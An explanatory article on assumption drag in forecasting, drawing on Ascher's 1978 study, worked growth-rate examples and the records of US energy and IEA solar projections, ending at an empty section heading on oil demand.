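# Assumption drag: why outdated core assumptions matter more than method in forecast accuracy

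## What a core assumption is and how it shapes a forecast

Assumption drag is the continued use of an assumption in forecasting after data have contradicted it. The term comes from the political scientist William Ascher. In *Forecasting* (1978), he compared fifty years of American forecasts in five fields with what happened, and attributed most of the inaccuracy to outdated core assumptions rather than crude methods. This matters to planners, who use forecasts reaching decades ahead to decide how many power plants, schools and roads to build, and to forecasters, who can spend a limited budget on a better model or on checking what goes into it.

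The method is the procedure that turns assumptions and data into a forecast. Craig, Gadgil and Koomey (2002), in *What Can History Teach Us*, describe the most common methods in energy forecasting. A trend projection fits a line to past values and extends it. In an econometric model, the analyst uses historical data to estimate how energy use has varied with price and income, then enters future prices and incomes to forecast energy use. End-use analysis adds up the energy people use for each purpose, such as lighting or cooling. Expert judgment without a formal model is also a method.

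All of these methods need something that past data cannot supply. Whoever extends the line on the graph paper assumes that the old growth rate will last, and the econometrician has to enter an oil price for a future year. A core assumption is a belief about the wider context, such as a growth rate, a birth rate or a price, that the forecaster feeds into the method and that largely determines the result. A forecaster can test whether an assumption is core by varying it across the range that informed people think possible and seeing how much the forecast changes. Whether an assumption is core also depends on the horizon, which is the time between making a forecast and the date it is about. An assumption that hardly affects next year's figure may determine the figure thirty years from now.

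Forecasters sometimes make a forecast without claiming that its assumptions will hold. This is a conditional forecast, which many fields call a projection, and it describes what follows if the assumptions do hold. For example, it might give a country's future population if present birth, death and migration rates continue. Ascher (2005), in *Forecasting for Environmental Decision Making*, gives the example of a global warming forecast that assumes governments will fail to enact the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty on greenhouse gas emissions. If governments do more than the forecast assumes, the gap between forecast and outcome is not a forecast error in the ordinary sense. That defense is legitimate, but it could excuse almost any miss. Stoto (1983), in *The Accuracy of Population Projections*, observes that users often read official projections as predictions, so he scores them all as predictions.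 This seems right where the forecaster chose the assumption as the most likely one, but it would be unfair to a scenario written as a warning.

### What a wrong growth rate does

Suppose a quantity is 100 today and a forecaster wants to predict its value in 20 years. She assumes growth of 4% a year and gets 219. Growth turns out to be 2%, and the quantity reaches 149. Her forecast is 47% too high, although she made no mistake in her method.

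If a second forecaster uses a more elaborate method with the same 4%, and the method raises his result by 5%, to 230, he is 55% too high. If it lowers the result by 5% instead, to 208, he is still 40% too high. Either way, both forecasts are too high by roughly ten times as much as they differ. Agreement as close as that between 219 and 230 does not make forecasts more reliable, as Ascher warns, because environmental forecasters commonly share outlooks, methods and data.

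How much the growth rate matters, compared with the method, depends on the horizon:

| Horizon | Forecast at 4% | Outcome at 2% | Overestimate | Overestimate if the method adds 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 122 | 110 | 10% | 16% |
| 10 years | 148 | 122 | 21% | 28% |
| 20 years | 219 | 149 | 47% | 55% |
| 40 years | 480 | 221 | 117% | 128% |

The error from the growth rate is smaller than the 5% difference between the methods for about the first two and a half years, and larger after that.

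The general formula is short. A quantity that starts at $P_0$ and grows exponentially at a continuous rate $g$ reaches $P_0 e^{gT}$ after $T$ years. Divide the forecast $F$ by the actual outcome $A$, take the natural logarithm, and the starting value drops out:

$$\ln\frac{F}{A} = (g_F - g_A)\,T$$

The left side is the log error, and the right side is the error in the growth rate times the horizon. In the example, annual growth of 4% and 2% corresponds to continuous rates of 3.92% and 1.98%. The difference of 1.94 percentage points comes to 0.388 over 20 years, and $e^{0.388}$ is 1.47, which is the same 47% overestimate.

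Real growth is never constant, but Stoto shows that the formula holds whatever path the quantity took, as long as $g$ stands for the average growth rate over the period. He divides the log error by the horizon to get the error in the average growth rate, which can be compared between a 5-year forecast for a large country and a 25-year forecast for a small one. To keep errors in the starting data out of the result, he measures the forecaster's growth from the forecaster's own estimate of the starting population, and true growth from the true starting population. A census that overcounts by 3% makes the forecast 3% too high at every horizon, whereas an error in the growth rate compounds.

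Errors in the assumed growth rate apparently did compound in population forecasts, although ups and downs in growth might have cancelled over a long period. Keilman (1998) reports that the demographer Nathan Keyfitz, who studied United Nations projections from the 1950s and 1960s, found that the error in the growth rate was more or less independent of the length of the forecast. If so, the log error in population size rises in proportion to that length.

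Craig and colleagues describe a real forecast that resembles the invented one. The last official United States forecast before the 1973 oil embargo assumed that the country's energy use would grow by 3.6% a year, and predicted that it would reach 201 exajoules in 2000 (an exajoule is a billion billion joules). Actual use that year was 103 exajoules. With a horizon of about 28 years, the formula gives an error of about 2.4 percentage points a year, so energy use must have grown by only a little over 1% a year.

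A forecast for a given year depends only on the average growth rate up to that year, so two mistakes can also cancel. *Resources in America's Future*, published in 1963 by the research institute Resources for the Future, assumed steady growth in energy use. Growth was faster than that until 1970 and then slowed dramatically, so the forecast for 1980 was about right. For 2000, the study's medium projection was 141 exajoules, compared with actual use of 103. An accurate forecast for a single year is therefore weak evidence that the assumptions were sound.

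### Three ways for an assumption to be wrong

In the invented example, the forecaster assumed 4% growth when the true figure was 2%. This error could have arisen in several ways. Growth may have been 2% for decades, and she took 4% from a faulty data series, so the assumption was wrong from the start. Or growth may have been 4% for decades and fallen to 2% some years before she made the forecast, but she kept the old figure, so an assumption that was once right was now out of date. Or growth may have long been 2% until a boom brought two years of 4%, and she mistook this temporary fluctuation for a trend shift, meaning a lasting change in the level or growth rate of a series.

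The forecast is 219 in every case, and you can't tell from the size of the error which history produced it. The term "assumption drag" applies only to the case where the assumption was out of date.

The definition also excludes forecasters whose assumptions are overtaken by later events. The 3.6% growth rate in the American energy forecast was close to that of the preceding two decades, and the forecast was made before the embargo. One can fault the forecasters for overconfidence, but no data had yet contradicted them. Drag can begin only with the next forecast. By 1975 one of them had cut the figure for 2000 to 172 exajoules, which was still more than 65% too high. How much of that excess counts as drag depends on what two years of new data could have shown him. *People make bad forecasts, then they move on* (2020), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog about projections by the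 US Department of Transportation, similarly argues that making a bad forecast matters less than repeating it after the data have refuted it.

A forecaster whose assumption was wrong from the start needs better data, or a second source to check the first. She needs to give recent data more weight if the assumption has gone out of date, and less if she mistook a temporary fluctuation for a lasting change.

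Suppose a forecaster sees eight years of 4% growth followed by two years of 2% growth. She could assume future growth of 3.6%, the average of all ten years, or 2%, the average of the last two. If the drop is a lasting change in trend, the 3.6% assumption makes her 20-year forecast 37% too high, while the 2% assumption gives the right answer. If growth returns to 4%, the 3.6% assumption makes the forecast only 7% too low, while the 2% assumption makes it 32% too low. Her data are identical in both cases when she makes the forecast. Knowing why growth fell might help her choose, but the growth figures don't contain that information.

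*How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl, 2005) describes how the oil crises of 1973 and 1979, along with falling real wages, made Danish road traffic decline for the first time in decades. Forecasters recalibrated their models, believing the decline would last. Traffic boomed again during the 1980s, and within about a decade the inaccuracy of Danish road forecasts rose from 3% to 55%. The paper calls this assumption drag and cites Ascher's definition. But the forecasters' original mistake was close to the reverse of drag, because they updated promptly in response to a fluctuation. The label fits only to the extent that they kept the 1970s calibration after traffic had recovered. A rule of always updating faster would have helped them in those later years, but it would also have led them to make the original mistake.

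### Two claims that need separate tests

Ascher concluded that core assumptions account for most forecast error and that more sophisticated methods add little accuracy. Either claim could be true without the other. They sound like one claim because, if the assumptions determine the forecast, the choice of method seems not to matter.

Suppose that wrong assumptions account for three quarters of the squared error in some set of forecasts, and that a better method removes the remaining quarter. Assumptions would then matter more than method, but method would still matter, since most forecasters would be glad to cut their squared error by a quarter. A sophisticated method might also improve the assumptions, for instance by detecting a trend shift earlier than a forecaster would by eye.

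An elaborate method with roughly correct price assumptions can still miss badly. In 1979 the economists Hudson and Jorgenson used an econometric model to forecast American energy use in 2000. According to Craig and colleagues, they assumed a crude oil price of roughly 25 dollars a barrel and an electricity price of about 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, in 2000 dollars, both close to that year's actual averages. Their forecast of 168 exajoules was more than 60% too high. Sanstad and others, whose analysis Craig and colleagues cite, blame the way such models handle technological change. They show that models of this type can be made to produce the correct total by entering energy prices several times the real ones. On that reading, the sophisticated method added little, but the price assumptions did not cause the error.

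A core assumption is a belief that comes from outside the forecasting method and that the forecaster could change without rebuilding the model. This excludes beliefs built into the model, such as a fixed relation between prices and energy use. Those are assumptions too, but if they counted here, nearly all error apart from chance and bad data would be assumption error, and the claim that assumptions matter more than method would be true by definition. Zarnowitz, in *The Record and Improvability of Economic Forecasting*, makes much the same distinction for economics when he separates wrong model specifications from wrong assumptions about outside events. He adds that economists should arguably be held responsible mainly for the specifications. The distinction is least clear in trend projection, where choosing the method almost amounts to choosing the assumption.

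Most of the evidence comes from retrospective audits, studies that collect old forecasts and compare them with outcomes. An audit can show that simple and elaborate methods missed by similar amounts, but it can't show why unless the auditor also recorded the inputs. Studies that match each forecast with its inputs bear more directly on the claim about assumptions. *How Forecast Accuracy Depends on Conditioning Assumptions* (2019), for example, pairs forecasts of German economic output with the assumptions behind them to estimate how much error would remain if every assumption had been right. Forecasting competitions test the claim about methods most directly. Their organizers run many methods on the same past data and score them on later data that they held back.

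## The 1978 comparison of forecasts across five fields

Most retrospective audits stay within one field, but Ascher covered expert forecasts in five: population, the economy, energy, transport and technology. He wrote for policy-makers and planners, who were committing large sums based on forecasts whose reliability no one knew how to judge. He wanted to tell them how accurate the various forecasting techniques were and what hidden biases they had.

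He found that a forecast's accuracy depends mainly on its core assumptions. Forecasters choose these more or less independently of the method, then use the method to work out what they imply. The choice of method is secondary when the assumptions are right, and no method can produce an accurate forecast from wrong ones. He also found that newer forecasts tended to be more accurate than older ones, and he attributed this to their more recent assumptions. On this view, a planner in 1975 should have preferred a rough forecast from 1974 to an elaborate one from 1968.

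Other writers of the 1970s shared Ascher's doubts about elaborate models. Bassie (1972), in *A Note on Scientific Method in Forecasting*, wrote that econometric models had so far brought no breakthrough in theory or in practical forecasting. *Forecasting with Econometric Methods* (1978) found little support in 41 studies for two beliefs held by most of the econometricians it surveyed. Shubik (1979) reviewed Ascher's book in the *Journal of Economic Literature*. Flyvbjerg and colleagues, who date the book to 1979 (probably citing its second printing), draw much the same lesson as Ascher. They found no improvement in traffic forecasts over thirty years and inferred that more realistic assumptions would probably help more than better models.

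### Core assumptions in the five fields

The birth rate is a core assumption in a forecast of total population several decades ahead, but it may not matter at all at shorter horizons. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *New economic projections* (1981) forecast that the number of Americans aged 16 to 24 in the labor force would fall by at least 1.5 million over the decade to 1990. Everyone who would be in that age group in 1990 was already at least six years old, so the forecast required an assumption about how many young people would look for work, but none about future births.

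The Bureau of Labor Statistics published three projections for the economy as a whole, with different assumptions about fiscal policy, labor force growth, productivity growth, unemployment and prices. It told readers to review those assumptions before judging the results.

Energy forecasters need to know how fast the economy will grow and how much energy that growth will take. Kraus (1985), in *Energy Scenarios*, reports that most estimates of energy demand from the early 1970s were too high because forecasters extended relationships and conditions from the 1960s that no longer held. He adds that a popular assumption of the 1960s, that West Germany would develop as the United States had, was partly wrong from the start because it held only for particular sectors, such as traffic and the move toward services.

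Transport forecasts depend on population, incomes, technology and the service the operator will run. The last assumption is unusual because the forecaster's own client may decide whether it comes true. For technology, the speed of adoption can matter as much as whether an invention works. In his 2005 chapter on environmental forecasting, Ascher writes that analysts readily propose new technologies as answers to environmental risks, but often underestimate how much the infrastructure will cost and how long the change will take.

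Forecasts in the five fields partly depend on one another. Energy forecasters commonly take economic growth from someone else's forecast, and economic forecasters need a figure for the labor force. If a population forecast is 10% too high, and an energy analyst multiplies it by a correct figure for energy use per person, the energy forecast will be too high by the same percentage. An auditor would count two failures, although only one assumption was wrong. Finding the same pattern in five fields is therefore weaker evidence than five independent tests would be.

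### What complex models are good for

In 1981 Ascher published an article on complex models, the large systems of equations that analysts use to forecast and to simulate policies. He judged their accuracy in forecasting economic and energy trends undistinguished, and expected it to remain so. But he thought analysts were making too little use of the models' ability to represent how the parts of a system depend on one another and to preserve counterintuitive results.

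In an invented example, a city widens a road, and some train passengers start to drive. The railway loses fares and cuts its service, which puts more people on the road, and traffic may end up slower than before. A forecaster who extends the past trend in road traffic will miss this result, because it comes from the link between the road and the railway. A panel of experts might dismiss it as implausible. A model that includes the link will produce the result whenever it follows from the numbers, unless analysts adjust the output to match their expectations.

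Ascher therefore suggested in the article that analysts build models with different structures, add models of individual processes to the usual models of whole economies, and run some models mechanically and others with human judgment. He also wanted models to include the way governments respond to the trends in them. That response was missing from the early models of the Club of Rome, a think tank known for its warnings about the limits to growth. As Ascher notes in the 2005 chapter, those models were built on the assumption that no one would respond to greatly increased pollution or to the depletion of resources.

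So a model can forecast poorly and still be useful for policy. In *On Selecting Policy Analysis Models by Forecast Accuracy*, Hendry and Mizon (1999) reach a similar position from economic theory. They argue that when no model matches the process that generates the data, statistical devices with no causal content may give the best forecasts. Such a device might predict next year's fuel consumption well, but it can't show how a fuel tax would change it. Choosing a policy model by its forecasting record would then be a mistake.

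It is hard to know when to trust a counterintuitive result, because a badly built model can produce one too. Ascher warns that highly complex models that include poorly understood factors can add error and make the uncertainty harder to assess. But he thinks improving models can be worth the money. In forecasting fish populations, for example, monitoring ocean temperatures and existing stocks is costly, and if the models describe the behavior of fish stocks badly, improving the models may be the better investment.

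### Comparing methods that faced different problems

Ascher compared existing forecasts, so he could not assign methods to forecasters at random. The forecasters had chosen their own methods. If they used elaborate methods on harder problems, similar errors would hide a real difference between the methods.

Suppose an agency gives its easy questions to an analyst who extends trends and its hard ones to a modeling team. On the easy questions, a naive forecast that assumes last year's growth will continue would miss by 10%, and the analyst also misses by 10%. On the hard questions, the naive forecast would miss by 40%, and the team misses by 20%. The team's average error is twice the analyst's, even though only the team did better than the naive forecast. To account for the difference in difficulty, an auditor can divide each forecast's error by the error of a naive forecast made on the same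 date for the same quantity.

Comparisons over time have the same problem. Kraus points out that energy forecasting techniques improved in the decade before 1985 without a matching gain in accuracy, and that outside conditions changed more in that decade than earlier. Better techniques may have helped while the task became harder. Conversely, errors in population forecasting can shrink because birth rates become more stable, even if no one has improved the method. The same doubt applies to the inference Flyvbjerg and colleagues draw from thirty years without improvement, since their period includes the oil crises.

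Studies that compare methods directly avoid much of this problem. Green and Armstrong (2015) reviewed 32 papers containing 97 comparisons of simple and complex forecasting methods. The balance of evidence did not favor complexity in any of the papers, and in the 25 with quantitative comparisons, complexity raised the error by 27% on average. This supports Ascher's doubts about sophisticated methods, but it fits less well with the idea that method hardly matters, since forecasters could reduce their error by choosing the right method. Green and Armstrong call a method simple if decision-makers can easily understand it and the relationships in its models. This differs from the distinction between trend projection and econometrics, because an econometric model with a few clear equations might count as simple.

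An audit is also limited to forecasts that someone published and kept. Forecasters with unusual assumptions may have had more trouble getting published. If so, the surviving forecasts are more alike in their assumptions than the full set made at the time.

This matters because an auditor can ask why some forecasts were more accurate than others, or why all of them were so far off. In the earlier example, the 20-year forecasts all assumed 4% growth when the true figure was 2%, and came out 40%, 47% and 55% too high. The differences between them were due entirely to method, since they shared the same assumption, but they were all so far off almost entirely because of that assumption. Ascher's conclusion is more plausible as an answer to the second question, which is the one that matters to someone deciding how many power plants to build.

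Forecasts for the same year are also exposed to the same surprises, so fifty forecasts that all miss the oil embargo are not fifty independent pieces of evidence about what makes forecasts fail. Fifty years of American history contain only a few shocks of that size, and different methods might have done better with a different few. Ascher himself later gave reasons for caution about track records. Some methods work well in one period and poorly in another, and developers keep revising their methods, so an early version's success may not carry over to the current one.

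### Recent forecasts and recent assumptions

Ascher's finding that older forecasts had larger errors is consistent with assumption drag, but their longer horizons could also explain it. For any given target year, an older forecast has both older assumptions and a longer horizon.

A simple model separates the two. Suppose a growth rate shifts at random each year, typically by $s$ percentage points, and that every shift is permanent. A forecaster looks $h$ years ahead and assumes the growth rate of $a$ years ago. Her typical error (the root mean squared log error, which for small errors is close to a percentage) is

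$$s\sqrt{a\,h^2 + \frac{h(h+1)(2h+1)}{6}}$$

The first term under the root comes from shifts that had already happened when she made the forecast. Each of them affects all $h$ years, which is why the horizon enters as a square. The second term comes from later shifts, which she could not have known about. Only the first term is drag. With typical shifts of 0.3 percentage points a year, the errors are:

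| Horizon | Error with a current growth rate | Error with a rate five years old | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.2% | 4.0% | 81% |
| 10 years | 5.9% | 8.9% | 52% |
| 20 years | 16.1% | 20.9% | 30% |

If two forecasts of 1980 both used assumptions that were fully up to date when they were made, the one made in 1960 would have a typical error of 16.1% and the one made in 1970 would have a typical error of 5.9%. Recent forecasts would therefore be much more accurate than old ones even if no forecaster had ever used an outdated assumption, so their greater accuracy alone is not evidence of assumption drag. Ascher's practical advice still holds, because a planner should prefer the 1970 forecast whatever the reason for its accuracy.

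To find drag, an auditor has to compare forecasts made in the same year for the same target year but based on assumptions of different ages. In the model, that means comparing 5.9% with 8.9%. The table also suggests looking at short horizons first. Five-year-old assumptions add more percentage points of error at 20 years than at 5, but that error is a smaller share of the total because shifts after the forecast add so much.

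The model assumes that forecasters can observe the current growth rate exactly, but real data mix lasting shifts with temporary fluctuations. A forecaster who waits a few years to see whether a change lasts will have a somewhat old assumption for a good reason, so an auditor should not count all of the first term as a mistake.

### Is the structure of a model an assumption?

Ascher's conclusion is also open to the conceptual objection that the line between assumption and method can look arbitrary. Beliefs built into a model have to count as method, because if they counted as assumptions, his finding would be true by definition.

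Several writers in the years after the book support the objection. Makridakis (1981), in *Forecasting accuracy and the assumption of constancy*, points out that statistical forecasting assumes the patterns in the data will stay the same, and that forecasters tend to forget this or leave it unstated. Andersen (1981), in *Why Mathematical Models of Public Policy Issues Often Don’t Work*, argues that complex models of social processes rest on five classes of assumptions, at least two of which come from theoretical argument and not strictly from data. According to Resources for the Future's *Projections in retrospect*, the economist Hans Landsberg listed obstacles to useful projection that involve both a model's inputs and the model itself. They include a change in a major parameter such as the rate of population growth, which a forecaster would enter as a number, and facile reliance on past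 relationships between series, which she may have built into the model.

The same mistaken belief can be classed as an assumption or as part of the method. Suppose two forecasters both believe that energy use will grow as fast as the economy. One enters energy growth of 4% a year directly. The other enters economic growth of 4% a year into a model that applies the same rate to energy use. The economy does grow by 4%, but energy use grows by only 2%. Both forecasters make the same error, yet an auditor who goes by the inputs will blame the first forecaster's assumption and the second forecaster's method.

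Omissions are even harder to classify. Ascher says that long-term environmental models often lacked inputs for technological progress, and that critics attacked the Club of Rome models for this. Leaving progress out has the same effect as assuming there will be none, but the analyst never entered that assumption as a value that someone could find and correct.

Ascher's claim about methods can be tested without a sharp line between methods and assumptions. In the 2005 chapter, he lists the methodological approach, such as econometrics or extrapolation, separately from the theory used within it, such as the relation between industrial growth and pollution in an econometric model. If "method" means only the general approach, his claim is that knowing the approach does little to help predict how accurate a forecast will be. An auditor can test this by comparing the errors of econometric forecasts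 with those of trend projections for the same quantity, date and horizon. The comparison could show that the claim is wrong, so it is not true by definition.

The other part of the reply is that, in practice, analysts can change some assumptions while leaving the rest of the model alone. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' three projections show how much depends on assumptions about five variables. Kraus makes the same distinction between narrow scenarios, in which the analyst varies only the conditions outside the system under study, and broad ones, in which the analyst also varies the conditions within it. Once the outcomes are known, an auditor can also estimate how much of the error came from the inputs. In *How Forecast Accuracy Depends on Conditioning Assumptions*, Engelke, Heinisch and Schult (2019) estimate that correct assumptions would have cut the root mean squared error of German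 forecasts from 1.52% to 1.13%. In *Assumption Errors and Forecast Accuracy*, Heinisch, Scaramella and Schult (2025) argue that ordinary regression understates the influence of wrong assumptions.

This reply works, but it does not always give a unique answer. Suppose a forecaster assumes that the economy will grow by 4% a year and that energy use will grow by 1% for every 1% of economic growth. She therefore forecasts energy growth of 4%. The economy actually grows by 3% and energy use grows half as fast, by 1.5%, so her error is 2.5 percentage points. Correcting the economic growth rate first lowers the forecast to 3%, so that input accounts for 1 point, or 40% of the error. Correcting the relationship between energy use and economic growth first lowers the forecast to 2%, and correcting the growth rate then removes only another 0.5 points, or 20% of the error. Either order is valid, so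 an auditor who says that assumptions caused a certain share of the error should say which correction came first or give both figures.

For some purposes, the distinction between assumptions and method doesn't matter. In *Assumptions, Disagreement, and Overprecision*, Little, Moore and colleagues model people who allow properly for uncertainty given their assumptions, but not fully for uncertainty about the assumptions themselves. Such people will be overconfident whether the neglected uncertainty is about an oil price or about the equation that uses it.

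Assumption drag can also affect a model's equations. The energy forecasters Kraus describes carried forward relationships from the 1960s as well as growth rates. Correcting an input would not have fixed those relationships, but a forecaster can sometimes compensate for an outdated one without knowing which it is. One method Hendry and Mizon mention is the intercept correction. If a model put last year's energy use at 100 and the actual figure was 90, the forecaster subtracts 10 from the model's next forecast. This helps if energy use has dropped to a permanently lower level. If its growth has slowed, the gap keeps widening and a fixed correction soon becomes too small. If a mild winter caused the shortfall, the correction introduces a new error.

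## Energy forecasts compared with outcomes

In 1979 the US Department of Energy reviewed several dozen forecasts of how much energy the country would use in 2000. Craig and colleagues later added the actual figure to the review's graph. It was at the very bottom of the forecast range, and almost every forecaster had considered a figure that low implausible.

Forecasters wrongly assumed that American energy use would keep growing in step with the economy, as it had for several decades before the 1973 oil embargo. The energy analyst Chauncey Starr, for example, plotted energy use against national output, extended the line, and assumed that output would keep growing at its postwar rate. Instead, the economy grew more slowly, and after the embargo it needed less energy per unit of output because firms and households responded to higher prices by becoming more efficient.

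Starr also projected the share of the country's energy used to generate electricity. It had been growing by 2.6% a year, and at that rate it would have reached 50% in 2000. The actual share was 33%. The trend had to end eventually, since the share would have passed 100% around 2027, but the graph could not be used to predict when it would end.

Even forecasters working after the first oil shock failed to foresee how the economy would respond, according to Berkeley Lab's *What can history teach us about forecasts of energy use?* (2002), a summary of the paper by Craig and colleagues. Stoto's measure, which divides the log error by the horizon, can show whether their growth assumptions improved. Here it is for four forecasts of American energy use in 2000, when actual use was 103 exajoules:

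| Forecast | Method | Exajoules in 2000 | Overestimate | Error in growth rate (points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resources for the Future, 1963 | Trends and judgment | 141 | 37% | 0.8 |
| Last official forecast before the embargo, 1972 | Trend projection | 201 | 95% | 2.4 |
| Official revision, 1975 | Revised projection | 172 | 67% | 2.1 |
| Hudson and Jorgenson, 1979 | Econometric model | 168 | 63% | 2.3 |

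The overestimate fell by a third between 1972 and 1979, nearly all of it because the horizon was shorter. The error in the growth rate hardly changed. Over a 21-year horizon, the 1972 growth-rate error would have produced a forecast 65% too high, about the same as Hudson and Jorgenson's.

This looks like assumption drag, but not all of the 2.3 points can count as drag. Oil prices rose steeply again in 1979, and a forecaster working that year could hardly have known how people would respond. Hudson and Jorgenson's price assumptions were about right, so the outdated belief in their forecast was in the model's equations.

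Other forecasters had adjusted by then. Joskow (2003), in *Energy Policies and Their Consequences After 25 Years*, reviewed two American studies published in 1979, one led by Sam Schurr and the other by Hans Landsberg, who had also led the 1963 study. Schurr's team expected energy use to keep growing, but more slowly than before, because of higher prices and better opportunities to save energy. Joskow judges that both studies have stood the test of time very well, although Landsberg's team was badly wrong about the price of oil. They assumed it would double by 2000, and thought it could be anywhere from about 40 to 60 dollars a barrel in 2002 prices. The actual price in 2000 was roughly 25 dollars.

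### Did any method avoid the error?

Craig and colleagues cite William Huss's study of forecasts by electric utilities between 1972 and 1982, in which econometric techniques failed to outperform trend extrapolation and judgment in any sector. Combinations of techniques did better than any single time-series technique he tested.

The Club of Rome's modelers used system dynamics, which represents the economy as stocks and flows with feedback between them. Their method was very different from Starr's, but their predictions of collapse also depended on an assumption, in this case that technology would not progress. The predicted collapse disappeared once analysts allowed for innovation and substitution.

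A case from the early 1980s is more direct evidence that assumptions can determine the output of an elaborate model. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria had spent several years and millions of dollars on a study of future energy supply. Will Keepin, a visiting scholar there, reproduced the study's results almost exactly with a hand calculator and some of its key input assumptions. So the model had added almost nothing to those assumptions. Anyone judging the forecast could have ignored the model, though Keepin's result doesn't prove the assumptions were wrong.

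End-use analysis seems to have avoided the error better than other methods. By the late 1970s nearly all households in California's Sacramento Valley had air conditioning, so new buyers could add little to electricity use for cooling. The California Energy Commission reasoned from this that growth in electricity use was likely to slow, and it was right. Someone extending a trend line would have had no reason to check how many homes still lacked air conditioning. In this case the method improved the assumption, which counts against Ascher's view that forecasters choose their assumptions more or less independently of the method. The commission still had to assume that people would not start cooling their homes more or building larger ones, and that assumption could have been wrong.

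The energy analyst Amory Lovins also came close with his 1976 "soft path" scenario, which the Department of Energy's review left out. Its total energy use for 2000 was almost exactly right. He based it on engineering and economic calculations of how much energy the country could save, which most other forecasters had neglected. But he was arguing that a low-energy future was feasible, and the scenario's details were less accurate than its total. It had energy use falling at the end of the century, while actual use grew by 1.7% a year in the 1990s. It also had no nuclear power in 2000 and far more renewable energy than the country used.

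Policy-makers at the time would have had trouble telling that the Lovins scenario was the accurate one. In a survey of almost 200 energy experts, those who favored growth and nuclear power gave the scenario's analytical quality an E, the lowest grade, while those who favored conservation and renewable energy gave it an A−.

### Official American projections

Koomey, Craig and colleagues (2003), in *Improving Long-Range Energy Modeling*, complain that forecasters rarely review their old forecasts. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Department of Energy's statistical agency, is an exception. It sometimes compares past projections from its *Annual Energy Outlook* with what happened. The figures below come from the EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022), which covers the main projection, or reference case, in editions since 1994, or since 2007 for electricity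 by source.

| Quantity | Average miss | Share of projections that were too high |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | 0.8 points a year | 61% |
| Total energy use | 9.2% | 81% |
| Energy use per dollar of GDP | 11.7% | 96% |
| Price of imported crude oil, after inflation | 45.6% | 33% |
| Electricity sales | 7.4% | 71% |
| Electricity from coal | 48.8% | 98% |
| Electricity from wind | 29.4% | 16% |
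| Electricity from solar | 46.2% | 20% |

The EIA was much better at projecting total energy use than the forecasters of the 1970s, although many of its projections had shorter horizons. Like them, it overestimated energy use per dollar of GDP, and it did so in almost every projection. Its projections of economic growth were too high only somewhat more often than too low. Many of these projections cover the same few years, so they are far from independent.

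The agency attributes part of this bias to its deliberate assumption, in the reference case, that current laws will not change. New laws have tended to reduce the energy needed per dollar of output. The reference case also assumes that tax credits for wind and solar power will expire on schedule, although Congress has extended them several times.

This is close to assumption drag, except that the EIA knows about the problem and tells its readers. In the EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective Review, 2014*, 93% of projections of energy use per dollar were too high. The 2022 figure of 96% includes most of the same projections, so the ones added since 2014 must have been too high even more often. Assuming unchanged laws is useful for estimating the effect of a new law, but a planner who treats the reference case as a forecast is relying on an assumption that has failed repeatedly.

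Some of the errors had causes other than policy. The EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) reports that energy use stayed roughly flat from the mid-2000s while successive editions of the Outlook projected growth. Besides new laws and efficiency standards, it cites the 2008 financial crisis, the pandemic and a shift toward less energy-intensive activity. The agency also underestimated how productive shale gas drilling would become. In some years, gas production exceeded even the agency's scenario that assumed faster development of shale gas. Cheap gas then displaced coal in power stations, which helps explain why nearly all the projections of coal power were too high.

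In the 2022 review, the EIA named two inputs from outside its model, oil prices and economic growth, as primary contributors to its errors. This supports Ascher's claim, but it is the agency's judgment, and the EIA did not calculate how much of the error the right inputs would have removed. Oil prices could plausibly account for some of the error, because oil turned out more expensive than projected about two thirds of the time, and higher prices would tend to push energy use below the projection.

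### The solar underestimates

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy policy, publishes the *World Energy Outlook* every year. Its projections of solar power have been too low for two decades. According to Energy Bulletin, the IEA expected in 2000 that the world would have 18 gigawatts of solar capacity in total by 2020. Pulse Ghana reports that in early 2016 the agency projected the world would add 50 gigawatts a year. According to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018), the main scenario of the 2018 edition had annual additions declining steadily to 90 gigawatts by 2035.

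A decline to 90 gigawatts implies that the world was already adding more than that in 2018. Additions that year were therefore at least 80% above the agency's projection from less than three years earlier, and at least five times the total capacity it had once expected for 2020.

In *A quick investigation of solar PV projections in the International Energy Agency's World Energy Outlook*, Koomey, a co-author of the 2002 paper on American energy forecasts, discusses a graph by the analyst Auke Hoekstra that compares successive editions. In each new edition, the agency raised its starting point to match the latest data but repeated the error of assuming that annual additions would stay at about that level.

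Suppose that annual additions are 100 gigawatts in year 0 and grow by 25% a year, which takes them to 305 gigawatts in year 5. A forecaster who updates the starting point every year, but always assumes no further growth, will produce these forecasts for year 5:

| Year of forecast | Forecast additions in year 5 | Underestimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 67% |
| 1 | 125 | 59% |
| 2 | 156 | 49% |
| 3 | 195 | 36% |
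| 4 | 244 | 20% |

A forecaster's errors can shrink every year even if her growth assumption never improves, and anyone who looked only at the errors might conclude that she was learning. The IEA's solar projections are a clearer example of assumption drag than the American forecasts of the 1970s, because each year's data contradicted the IEA's assumption of no growth and the agency used those same data to set its new starting point.

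The IEA replies that its scenarios are not forecasts. Oman Observer's *Oil & Gas demand to grow until 2050, peak around 2030* reports the agency as saying that they explore a range of outcomes under different assumptions. This defense implies that governments did more for solar power than the scenarios assumed. A critic quoted in pv magazine USA's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020) objects that the agency can explain away any error this way, while outsiders cannot see how the model works.

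If cautious policy assumptions caused the underestimates, the IEA's scenarios with much stronger policies should have been about right or too high. pv magazine's *IEA’s World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025) describes a review of the outlooks since 1993, in which even the most progressive scenarios vastly underestimated the growth of solar power. This isn't conclusive, since governments may have done more for solar than they did even in those scenarios. But Carbon Brief's *‘Exceptional new normal’* reports that expected growth in wind and solar rose significantly after the IEA updated its assumptions about the cost of financing new projects, so at least part of the problem was an outdated assumption about cost rather than policy.

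The same review found the IEA's projections of total energy demand largely accurate, pv magazine reports. Solar power was such a small part of the total that even a very large percentage error in forecasting it barely affected the overall projection. By 2024 the agency no longer projected a flat path for solar. Evans and Viisainen (2024), in *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals*, calculate from that year's outlook that solar generation will quadruple by 2030.

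### Oil demand under two sets of assumptions

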